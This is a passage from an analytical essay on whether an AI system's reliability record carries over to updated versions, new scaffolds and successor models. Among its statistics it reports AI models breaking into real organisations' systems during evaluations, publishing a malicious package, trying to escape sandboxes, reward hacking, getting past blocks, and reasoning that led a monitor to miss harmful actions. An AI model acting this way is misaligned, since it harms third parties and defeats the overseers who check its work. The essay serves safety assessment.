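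Another fault came from numerical precision. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of one) and then draws one at random. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token was sometimes left out of the draw, because two steps of the calculation rounded differently and could identify different tokens as the most probable. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

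Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in question. Although Anthropic knew when it had made each change, it did not immediately connect the surge in complaints on 29 August to that day's traffic change.

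### Claude Code in spring 2026

The 2026 changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning because long delays made the program appear frozen. A second change was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product all missed the bug. The last change added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100.

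Anthropic tested that instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. When it later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. If an update lowers a model's pass rate on coding tasks from 80% to 77%, a comparison needs about 2,900 separate tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

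According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's checks also failed because its staff were using different builds from the public and because the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions. People outside Anthropic still noticed the problems. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her audit, but InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match.

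Three mistakes and their corrections gave Claude Code seven configurations between early March and late April, including those before the first mistake and after the last correction. Of the five in between, the longest lasted 22 days and the shortest lasted three. At the invented assistant's traffic, those periods would support bounds of about 1 in 220,000 and 1 in 30,000. Most updates never appear in a postmortem. Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days from 10 to 20 April. A developer who restarted the count with each new version number would have about 20,000 sessions per version and a bound of about 1 in 6,700.

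These incidents were mostly frequent, visible failures, and people noticed them because so many users complained. If an update instead raised the invented assistant's failure probability from one in a million to one in 100,000, incidents would come every three days or so rather than every 33. If the developer then withdrew the update after four days for some other reason, there would be a 30% chance that no incident had occurred, in which case nobody would learn that the update had been ten times as dangerous as the previous version.

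### Detecting a change from outside

In an early attempt to track a model from outside, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime", so the test could not distinguish a loss of ability from a change in the default guess. A revised version of the study added composite numbers and reported a fall from 84% to 51%. A model that always gave the same answer would also score about 51%.

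The objection bears on whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but a change in behaviour is enough to undermine a reliability claim. Software that relied on the March version's answers would have started to fail in June even if the model had lost no capability.

Later methods test only whether anything has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the model has the same parameters at two dates. A good detector rarely raises a false alarm, rarely misses a real change and costs little to run. The simplest approach is to send the same prompts at both dates and test whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed such a test in 2024 under the name *model equality testing*. With about ten answers per prompt, it had a median power of 77%, meaning that it detected a typical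 alteration 77% of the time. When they compared commercial services with the original weights of Meta's Llama models, the test distinguished the answers of 11 of 31 services from the original's.

Some APIs also return the probability of each token they produce, which makes updates much easier to detect than the answers alone do. Suppose that an update raises the chance that a model begins its answer with "Yes" from 60% to 61%. Someone who sees only the answers needs about 37,000 from before the update and 37,000 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the API reports the probability, and it varies by about 0.2 percentage points between requests, one request before the update and one after it are usually enough. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* introduces a statistical test that accounts for this variation, and reports that it can detect even a single step of fine-tuning.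 The test works only with APIs that return token probabilities, and many do not.

Regular testing largely makes up for not knowing the date of the last change. An outsider who tests the invented assistant once a day, with a test that detects every change, knows that date to within a day. The bound is then about 7.5 in a million, compared with 7 in a million if the exact date is known. Each false alarm restarts the count unnecessarily. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about five false alarms in 100 days, almost as many as the six real changes. A missed change is more dangerous than a false alarm, because the assessor then counts the old version's sessions as evidence about the new one.

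The test must also reach the part that changed. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, an outsider needs to send about 375 independent requests to have a 95% chance that at least one is misrouted. Requests from one account are not independent, because of sticky routing. On Google's cloud platform, where fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted, the same chance would require at least 750,000 independent requests. No test of the API could have found the Claude Code faults of 2026. A test of Claude Code itself would have found the lost reasoning only if it left a session idle for an hour and then resumed it.

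A detected change also doesn't show whether p has risen. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an incident rate has doubled from one to two per million sessions, a developer would need about 24 million sessions of each version, more than two years of the invented assistant's traffic. A test of token probabilities can show that the old record may no longer apply, but it can't replace that record as evidence about p.

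### Proven in use

Older industries have had to decide whether a component's record still counts after the component changes. The safety standard IEC 61508 lets engineers treat a component as "proven in use" if they have documented evidence, for a specific configuration, that dangerous faults are unlikely. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close enough. If they differ, the engineers must carry out an *impact analysis* to determine what the difference could affect and what they need to check again.

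ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, has similar rules and also requires an analysis of changes to the component. At its strictest level, it requires about 1.2 billion hours of service without an observable incident to support a rate below one per billion hours. This is the zero-failure bound at 70% confidence, where the numerator is 1.2 instead of the 3 used at 95%. The confidence level is modest, but the standard is strict about which hours count.

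Impact analysis depends on version control, so that engineers know which configuration produced each hour of service. It also depends on boundaries inside the system. If a car maker changes the radio's display and can show that the display cannot send anything to the brakes, the brakes' service history still counts as evidence of their reliability. Much of the software around an AI model has such boundaries, but the model itself doesn't, because every task runs through the same weights and system prompt. For example, Anthropic's instruction to write shorter text made Claude worse at coding.

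Version control also lets a developer reuse an earlier version's reliability record after a rollback. If the hypothetical assistant's developer withdraws the seventh version and restores exactly the sixth, the sixth version's 430,000 sessions count as evidence again. OpenAI's rollback to an earlier GPT-4o would qualify if the servers and system prompt also returned to their earlier state. xAI's July repair would not, because xAI removed the old instructions and then, in its own words, "refactored the entire system".

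### Is a small change never covered?

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) applies the standards of these industries to an AI model. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The evidence is mostly tests in which the model failed to act stealthily or to exploit facts about its own situation. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the safety case.

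The reviewers object that developers update frontier models continually between major releases. They write that evidence for one version "provides no guarantee" for the next without "assured change control and regression testing" (running the old tests again after each change). Their example is the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 by sending out a faulty configuration update for a product that had already been validated. They also criticise the safety case's expiry date, because DeepMind extends its conclusion to "immediate successors" within four months without tying that limit to anything measurable. The reviewers want explicit triggers for a new assessment, including any model update.

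Taken literally, "no guarantee" is too weak to settle much, because a record doesn't guarantee anything about tomorrow's sessions with the same version either. What a developer needs to know is how much of the old evidence survives a given update. Imagine running every session on both versions, with the same input and the same random draws. The new version can fail only where the old one fails too, or where the two behave differently. So if d is the share of sessions in which they behave differently,

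p_new ≤ p_old + d

For some updates d is zero. For example, if the developer rewrites the billing software and the logs confirm that the model's inputs and outputs are unchanged, the whole record carries over. The inequality also covers updates that affect few sessions. If an update affects only sessions resumed after an idle hour, and these are one in 100,000, the bound rises from one in a million to at most 11 in a million. The 2026 caching bug shows why it is important to check which sessions an update actually affects, as well as which it was meant to affect.

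An update that only takes something away needs no estimate of d. For example, withdrawing the assistant's permission to delete files can't raise the chance that it deletes a database. A stricter filter is similar, as long as refusals don't count as incidents and users don't rephrase refused requests until something worse gets through.

The inequality is useless for fine-tuning, which changes at least a word or two in nearly every long answer and so brings d close to one, although most of the changes are harmless. Comparing the probabilities of answers gives a finer bound. If the new version is never more than c times as likely as the old one to give any particular answer, then p can rise at most c-fold. But c grows quickly with the length of the answer. If fine-tuning raises the probability of each token by no more than 1%, the probability of a 500-token answer can still rise by a factor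 of 1.01^500, or about 145. For p to rise that much, the small increases would have to fall on exactly the answers that count as failures, which is unlikely after an unrelated update. Training on users' approval is more of a concern, because it can push every answer in the same agreeable direction.

Regression tests can catch frequent failures. If a suite of 1,000 relevant tests finds none, the failure rate on such tests is at most 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the invented assistant's bound. Releasing an update to 1% of users first, as many developers do, gives the assistant 300 sessions a day on the new version. If the update fails in one session in 100, staff have a 95% chance of seeing a failure on the first day. To rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000, they would need 1,000 days without a failure. Gradual release is worth doing because it limits how many people a bad update reaches,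 but it can't replace the previous version's record.

The developer's confidence in the new version then depends on how likely they think the update is to matter. Suppose they are 99.9% sure that the old version meets its target, and would be 90% sure of a version with no record. If there is a 10% chance that the old version's record no longer applies to the new one, their confidence in the new version is 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 98.9%. If the chance is 1%, it is 99.8%. The old record therefore still gives some support after a small change, and the size of the discount depends on evidence about the change, which change control and regression testing can provide. This agrees with the reviewers' objection, including the condition they attached to it.

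A developer could try to estimate the discount from past updates, but seven clean versions in a row are weak evidence. By the usual 5% convention, they are compatible with as many as 35% of versions being bad, and lowering that figure to 10% takes 29 clean versions. If the April update was one of GPT-4o's five major updates, then one in five went badly wrong, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share of bad updates runs from about 0.5% to 72%. These figures assume that updates are independent draws from one process, but a developer usually changes its process after a bad update.

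Small discounts for individual updates add up. If updates came every two weeks, as with the invented assistant, DeepMind's four months would contain about eight of them. If each has a 10% chance of mattering, the chance that none matters is 43%, and if each has a 1% chance, it is 92%. A limit stated in updates, with changes to the weights or the system prompt counting for more, would track the risk more closely than one stated in months. The reviewers' proposal to reassess after every model update is the most cautious option, but a review as thorough as theirs could not keep up with an update every two weeks, so the developer has to choose which updates to review.

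## New scaffolds, tools and environments around the same model

Developers sometimes put an existing model in a new product, and customers sometimes connect it to new tools. This happens more often as agentic use grows. A failure probability belongs to the whole deployed system, not just the weights, so a model's reliability record doesn't automatically carry over to a new deployment. People are tempted to assume it does because the model keeps its name and version number. The scaffold and the environment supply much of the text that the model reads, and they also determine what its output does. If the invented assistant writes a command that deletes a customer table, a chat window displays the command, while an agent with database access runs it, so the same tokens cause an incident only in the second case.

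As with kinds of use, p is a weighted average over the situations a session can reach, such as a task that turns out to be impossible. Users, the scaffold and the environment largely determine how often sessions reach each situation. The chance of an incident in each situation depends on the model's *dispositions*, its lasting tendencies to behave in a certain way in a given kind of situation, and on what the scaffold allows.

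A new scaffold can change p in four ways. It can change which actions are possible, as with the database. It can change how long a run lasts. If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an incident, the chance of an incident is about three in a million for a session of three actions and about 1 in 500 for a run of 2,000. It can change what the model is told through the system prompt, tool descriptions and tool results. It can also change whether anyone checks the work, and who.

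### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, its operator, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (scaffolds). The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The provider harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider harness.

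Those two scores come from different reasoning effort settings, but the gap appears at every setting. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. With effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, so the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

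A developer who had tested Astra only in the standard harness might have concluded that some tasks were beyond it. A developer could make the same mistake about dangerous tasks. An agent may have a clean record because its old scaffold made it too forgetful to finish anything harmful. A better scaffold should also prevent some ordinary mistakes, so the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether p went up or down.

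### Refusals in chat and as an agent

There is more direct evidence for safety behaviour. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) compared the same model on the same requests in a chatbot's input format and an agent's. The model refused 58% of harmful requests in the chatbot format and 3% in the agent format. The researchers also found a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusal. It separated the chatbot inputs with a score of 0.927, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored 0.740 on the agent inputs.

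A model can also refuse a request in words while carrying it out, as *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found in tests with 2,304 prompts. In some cases, models used tools to carry out as many as 66% of the requests they refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the five models, so its weakening can't be the whole explanation.

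*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares two of OpenAI's models with five research agents built on each. GPT-5.2 alone refused 98.7% of direct unsafe requests, while the agents built on it refused between 18.7% and 95.3%. The agents therefore failed to refuse about 4 to 60 times as often as the model alone, though these multiples are rough because the model's 1.3% non-refusal rate has a standard error of 0.7 points. The correction for a given scaffold also varies with the model. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.2, ChemToolAgent's refusal rate fell by 11 points and Biomni's rose by 5.

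It is hard to identify which part of a scaffold makes a model less safe. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) tested five models in eight configurations and found that they refused less often when they could retrieve information from sources such as Wikipedia and the web. Prompts that asked for safe behaviour restored only some of the refusals. The paper suggests that instructions such as "search the web" steer a model towards finishing the task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gave six models largely the same test items, directly and through three scaffolds. Because each scaffold has its own internal prompts, the paper attributes any effect to the scaffold as a whole.

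Scaffolds can also make a model safer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes MOSAIC, a scaffold that adds a separate step of reasoning about safety and makes refusal one of the actions an agent can choose. GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused a harmful task without MOSAIC, but with it both refused more than 90% of them and still completed nearly all the harmless tasks.

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately sent unsafe requests, and failures were common enough to measure. The results do not show how a scaffold would change the rate of a one-in-a-million failure. But if a scaffold can make common failures 60 times as frequent, a developer needs some reason to think that the rate of rare ones would stay the same.

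### Four incidents in Anthropic's evaluations

In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The Hugging Face incident had prompted it to check its tests, and it disclosed three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, a model has to find secret information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products.

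The models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a nearly identical name. This happened in four separate runs. The model recognised that the company was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, it mostly described the internet as a simulation.
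- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It looked elsewhere and broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work because of a fault in the harness. It then got into a third party's machine.

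Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it found the first three cases. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, including the Opus 4.6 case from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

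Nobody noticed the incidents when they happened. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything, and the January case went unnoticed for about seven months. Until late July, Anthropic could have claimed a clean record for these evaluations in good faith. An automated check might not have exposed the mistake. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated and the monitor treated it that way too. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

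### Two rates that don't transfer

The first scan found about one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the wider one found about one per 120 million. The second rate is some 2,600 times lower, although Claude had not become safer between the scans. Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of which probably offered no opportunity for such an incident.

Random error matters much less. If the four incidents were independent, the 95% upper limit on the second rate would be about one in 53 million, little more than twice the estimate. But they probably had a common cause, since one partner, Irregular, built all the evaluations in which they occurred, and four of the seven runs attacked the same company.

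Both rates are the chance that a session offers an opportunity multiplied by the chance that the model takes it. If a model takes such an opportunity 31% of the time, as Claude Opus 5 did in one of Anthropic's simulations, a rate of one in 120 million means that about one transcript in 37 million offered the opportunity. If a customer runs the same model as an agent with live internet access, and one session in 1,000 presents a comparable opportunity, incidents would occur in about one session in 3,200, which is 37,000 times as often.

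The rates could also be too high for another environment. Anthropic reports that the hacking filters on its model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a product can reach the internet without a misconfiguration, because many customers grant access deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

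Anthropic's simulations show how much one model's rate can vary. The first was a hacking exercise with no solution within its stated scope. The second was a coding task that the model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in). The third was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in the coding tasks | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
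|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises and never tried to escape in the coding tasks. Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often than Mythos 5 but did severe harm a third as often. A developer with only the last column would have seen no bad behaviour from any model. The columns count different acts, so the environment doesn't explain all of the variation. Anthropic warns against relying on the absolute rates because the software that ran the simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour.

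The same caution applies to a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Astra's result is encouraging for that test, but it doesn't bound the model's failure rate in a customer's network.

### Misconfiguration or disposition

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, it still called the misconfiguration the proximate cause, but it also blamed the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

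Anthropic reached this conclusion partly by replaying the transcripts. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% that way. When Anthropic made the signs of a real internet stronger, the model mentioned more often that the internet might be real but went ahead about as often as before. When told unambiguously that the server was real, the model dropped its original plan every time, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

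In other replays, changes to the scaffold made incidents less common. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. That fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator prohibited access. The internal research model stopped within four turns of losing its target in every replay where its instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty. A reminder of the task's scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. A longer run therefore adds opportunities for an incident and can also weaken the effect of earlier instructions, so the calculation that treated 2,000 actions as independent may be too optimistic.

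Critics think that Anthropic has put too much weight on operations. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back. Mowshowitz argues that operational excellence is enough only if the problems are the kind Anthropic's methods can solve. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he objects to a belief he has encountered at the company that all the problems are prosaic. Some security engineers take nearly the opposite view. Ramy Rahman of the security company ArmorCode told SC Media that organisations should stop treating the model as the primary security boundary, because sooner or later it will misunderstand its scope.

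The misconfigured network and the models' disposition to continue were both necessary, since a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents and so would models that stopped. Training affects whether models stop. Anthropic left some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure out of Mythos 5's final training, and now calls this a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of them showed less biased reasoning in simulations. The misconfiguration belongs to the test environment, where engineers can fix it, but the disposition is in the model's weights and goes wherever the model is used. For a claim about a new environment, it's therefore safer to treat disposition as being as important as the critics say, even if Anthropic is right about what set off these incidents.

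Large transcript scans provide better evidence about pervasive dispositions than about those that appear only in rare contexts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates undetected severe pervasive misalignment as very unlikely, but lists among its limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts are good evidence against a tendency to break into systems at every opportunity, if many of those transcripts contained an opportunity. They are weak evidence about what a model does after ten hours on an impossible task with open network access, because few transcripts can have contained that combination.

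So far, this analysis of the causes comes only from Anthropic. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, but its November 2026 report on Anthropic is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### When an old record still counts

As with updates, the case for reusing a record is strongest when a change only removes permissions. Suppose the invented assistant's developer blocks file deletion with software outside the model and changes none of the text that the model receives. Each session then runs as it would have under the old scaffold until the model tries to delete a file. If the software ends the session there, and stopping halfway is not itself an incident, the old bound of one in a million carries over.

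If the session continues, the model sees an error message, and the old logs contain no evidence about what it does next. The inequality for updates, p_new ≤ p_old + d, still applies, and we can estimate d from those logs. If the assistant deleted files in 300 of its 3,000,000 sessions, d is about 1 in 10,000, and the bound on p_new is about 1 in 9,900.

Blocked sessions need this allowance because a block rules out failures that require the blocked action but can make others more likely. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after failing to complete the task on its assigned target. Anthropic also ran a limited number of replays of the incidents with auto mode, a Claude Code feature that denies actions it considers dangerous. In these replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a block, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. A developer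 who removes a permission should therefore also give the agent a working way to abandon the task.

The argument also depends on the developer leaving the description of the deletion tool in the prompt, even though the tool no longer works. Removing the description would change the model's input in every session, and the experiments on refusals show that such changes can have large effects. The developer would then have to treat d as close to one until tests showed otherwise.

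Adding a rule that a person must approve each action works the same way as removing a permission. The argument fails for a scaffold that adds permissions, because the record contains no sessions in which the model could have used them. It also fails for the part of a run that goes beyond the length of the runs in the record.

An old record is more useful if the developer has counted opportunities for an incident as well as sessions. Suppose the logs contain 3,000 independent sessions in which the assistant was stuck and could have reached a system outside its task, and it never did. The chance of an incident per opportunity is at most about 1 in 1,000. In a new environment where 1 session in 100 offers the opportunity, such incidents should occur in at most about 1 session in 100,000. This assumes that the model responds to opportunities in the same way in both environments. Mythos 5's rates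 of 82%, 59% and 0% in Anthropic's simulations are a good reason to test that assumption in the new environment before relying on it.

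## Carrying a clean record over to a successor model

A successor model has different weights, and none of the old model's sessions ran on it. After a small update or a change of scaffold, the developer can often point to sessions that would have gone the same way before and after. But a successor words nearly every answer differently, so p_new ≤ p_old + d gives no useful limit. Anyone who cites the old model's clean record as evidence for its successor also needs a belief that links the two, usually that the new model is at least as safe. Reliability engineers have calculated how much such a belief strengthens the case for the new model.

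### "No worse than the old one"

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an old safety system and a new one that engineers think is better. For example, a nuclear plant might replace its shutdown software while the plant and the requirements stay the same. Regulators already accept informal versions of the argument that an old system's record can support its replacement. French railway law requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was before, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route to approval for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

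The assessor doesn't know either system's failure probability, so their beliefs form a *joint prior*, a probability distribution over pairs of values (p_old, p_new). This distribution can be pictured as weight spread over a square, with p_old on the horizontal axis and p_new on the vertical axis. The new system is no worse than the old one on and below the diagonal, and the assessor's confidence that this is the case is c, the share of the weight in that region. Because c does not specify how the weight is distributed within the region, Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference and report the highest expected failure probability consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

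Suppose the assessor knows the old system's failure probability, p_old, exactly and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, the new system is exactly as good as the old one with probability c and otherwise fails every time, so its expected failure probability is 1 − c(1 − p_old). If an old assistant fails once in a million sessions and the developer is 90% sure the new one is no worse, this is about 10%.

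A little testing of the new system removes most of that pessimism. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant is 95% sure that the old model's p is at most one in a million and 90% sure that the successor is no worse. Before the successor has served anyone, its worst-case expected failure probability is 15%. After one day of 30,000 sessions without a failure, the formula of Littlewood and colleagues gives about 3 in a million. An assessor who ignored the old model and started from a uniform prior would estimate about 33 in a million after the same day, so the old record lowers the estimate by a factor of eleven in this example.

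After 100 clean days the worst case is one in a million, and it never falls further because the developer has stated no belief about values of p_old below that. Stating a complete prior for the old system lowers the floor without removing it. If the prior is Beta(1, 1,000), which has a mean of about 1 in 1,000, the floor is about 1 in 10,000 when c is 90% and 1 in 100,000 when c is 99%. The worst-case prior assigns all of the doubt about improvement to the cases in which the old system was best and hardest to match. Some belief that the old system is free of faults removes the floor, but few developers could justify it for an AI model.

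Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the old system's distribution as the prior for a new system can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system fails either once in 10,000 sessions or once in 10, with equal probability, and the new one passes 100 sessions. With the old distribution as the prior, those sessions all but rule out the bad case, and the expected failure probability is about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the engineers had reduced the bad case from one failure in 10 to one in 100 and left the other case unchanged. The fault is now harder to find, because a system that fails once in 100 sessions has a 37% chance of passing the test. The expected failure probability after the test is about 1 in 360, or 27 times higher. Training that makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it could likewise make it harder to find when testing a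 successor model.

### How much of the old record transfers

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, extend the method to count failure-free runs of both systems. They also apply it to one system that moves to a new environment, because the mathematics is the same. In their example, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another. The target is at most one fatal event per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. The company is 90% sure that the car achieves one per 10 billion miles in each city, and it has some confidence that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. If that confidence is 95%, their formula gives these requirements:

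| Clean miles in the first city | Clean miles needed in the second |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

In the worst case, half of the company's 10% doubt about the second city is the possibility that the car is unsafe in both cities, and the other half is the possibility that it is excellent in the first and unsafe in the second. Miles in the first city can remove only the first half. If the company is only 80% sure that the second city is no more dangerous, the whole 10% can be of the second kind, and no number of miles in the first city reduces the requirement.

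The last row rises for a reason similar to the one that makes confidence fall in a long clean record. Ten billion clean miles make it likely that the car is nearly perfect in the first city, but Salako and colleagues point out that none of the beliefs they model for the company rules out a car that is nearly perfect there and unsafe elsewhere. An assessor can call such a car implausible, but needs evidence for that claim.

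A model's clean record is evidence about dangers that its successor would share, such as a habit that the training data encourages in every version, but not about dangers that first appear in the successor.

### One draw per trained model

How confident a developer can be that a successor is "no worse" depends on the reason for believing it, and Salako and colleagues give several. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system, the new system can fail only where the old one did. If they remove known defects, it will probably fail less often, though repairs sometimes introduce new faults. A better development process is a weaker reason because it only usually produces a better system. The new system may have turned out unusually badly for its process, or the old one unusually well.

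A new model mostly fits the last description. Training fixes its dispositions, and every session with that model shares them. Someone who tosses one coin a million times learns that coin's bias very precisely but has still sampled only one coin from the mint. Similarly, a billion clean sessions with one model can show that this model rarely fails, but they count as one observation for the claim that the training process yields safe models, because the sample size for that claim is the number of models.

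If each training run independently produces a bad model with probability q, the zero-failure calculation gives a 95% upper limit on q of about 26% after ten good models in a row and 14% after twenty. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 good models in a row, and 1% takes 299. An estimate of q would be lower than these limits. For example, after ten good models, an assessor who started with a uniform prior on q would put the chance of a bad eleventh model at 1 in 12.

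Successive models are not independent draws, since a developer reuses data, training methods, staff and tests. This dependence makes a good model's successor more likely to be good, but it also makes a run of good models weaker evidence than the same number of independent draws would be. Suppose each model inherits its predecessor's disposition with probability h, and otherwise gets a new one that is bad with probability q. After ten good models, the chance that the next is bad is (1 − h)q. The table gives the 95% upper limits.

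| Chance of inheritance at each step, h | Limit if the next step is like the earlier ones | Limit if the next model is a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 23% | 46% |
| 90% | 9% | 88% |

If the ten models were near-copies of one another, an eleventh near-copy is probably good too. But near-copies provide few independent samples, so their record is poor evidence about what happens after a large change. A developer who stresses how alike its past models were therefore weakens the case for a very different successor. The clean record also doesn't determine h, because ten good models look the same whether they inherited their good behaviour or acquired it separately.

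All of these limits assume that q stays the same, which requires a stable training process. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* summarises what Anthropic disclosed about its training process in August 2026. In February, Anthropic undid three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task as intended. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% of the environments had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings.

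Anthropic then trained a model on 80 real environments in which it had found reward hacking or judged it possible. In simulations, that model tried to escape its sandbox, attacked internal systems and outside infrastructure, and altered its own reward function. The same model without this training did nothing comparable, and neither did Anthropic's released models. So the mix of training environments can determine whether a model behaves badly. The April review probably lowered q, but models from before and after it are not draws from one process, so a developer who counts them together is assuming that the change was harmless.

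### Anthropic's continuity argument

Anthropic has set out a continuity argument in a series of risk reports. They ask whether its models might, without human direction, sabotage the company's systems or safety research in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Mythos Preview, contains the argument in four steps:

1. Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 lacked the ability to hide coherent, dangerous goals reliably across heavy use.
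2. If any of them had been pursuing such goals, Anthropic would have seen warning signs.
3. It saw none after releasing them.
4. Mythos Preview comes from a similar enough development process.

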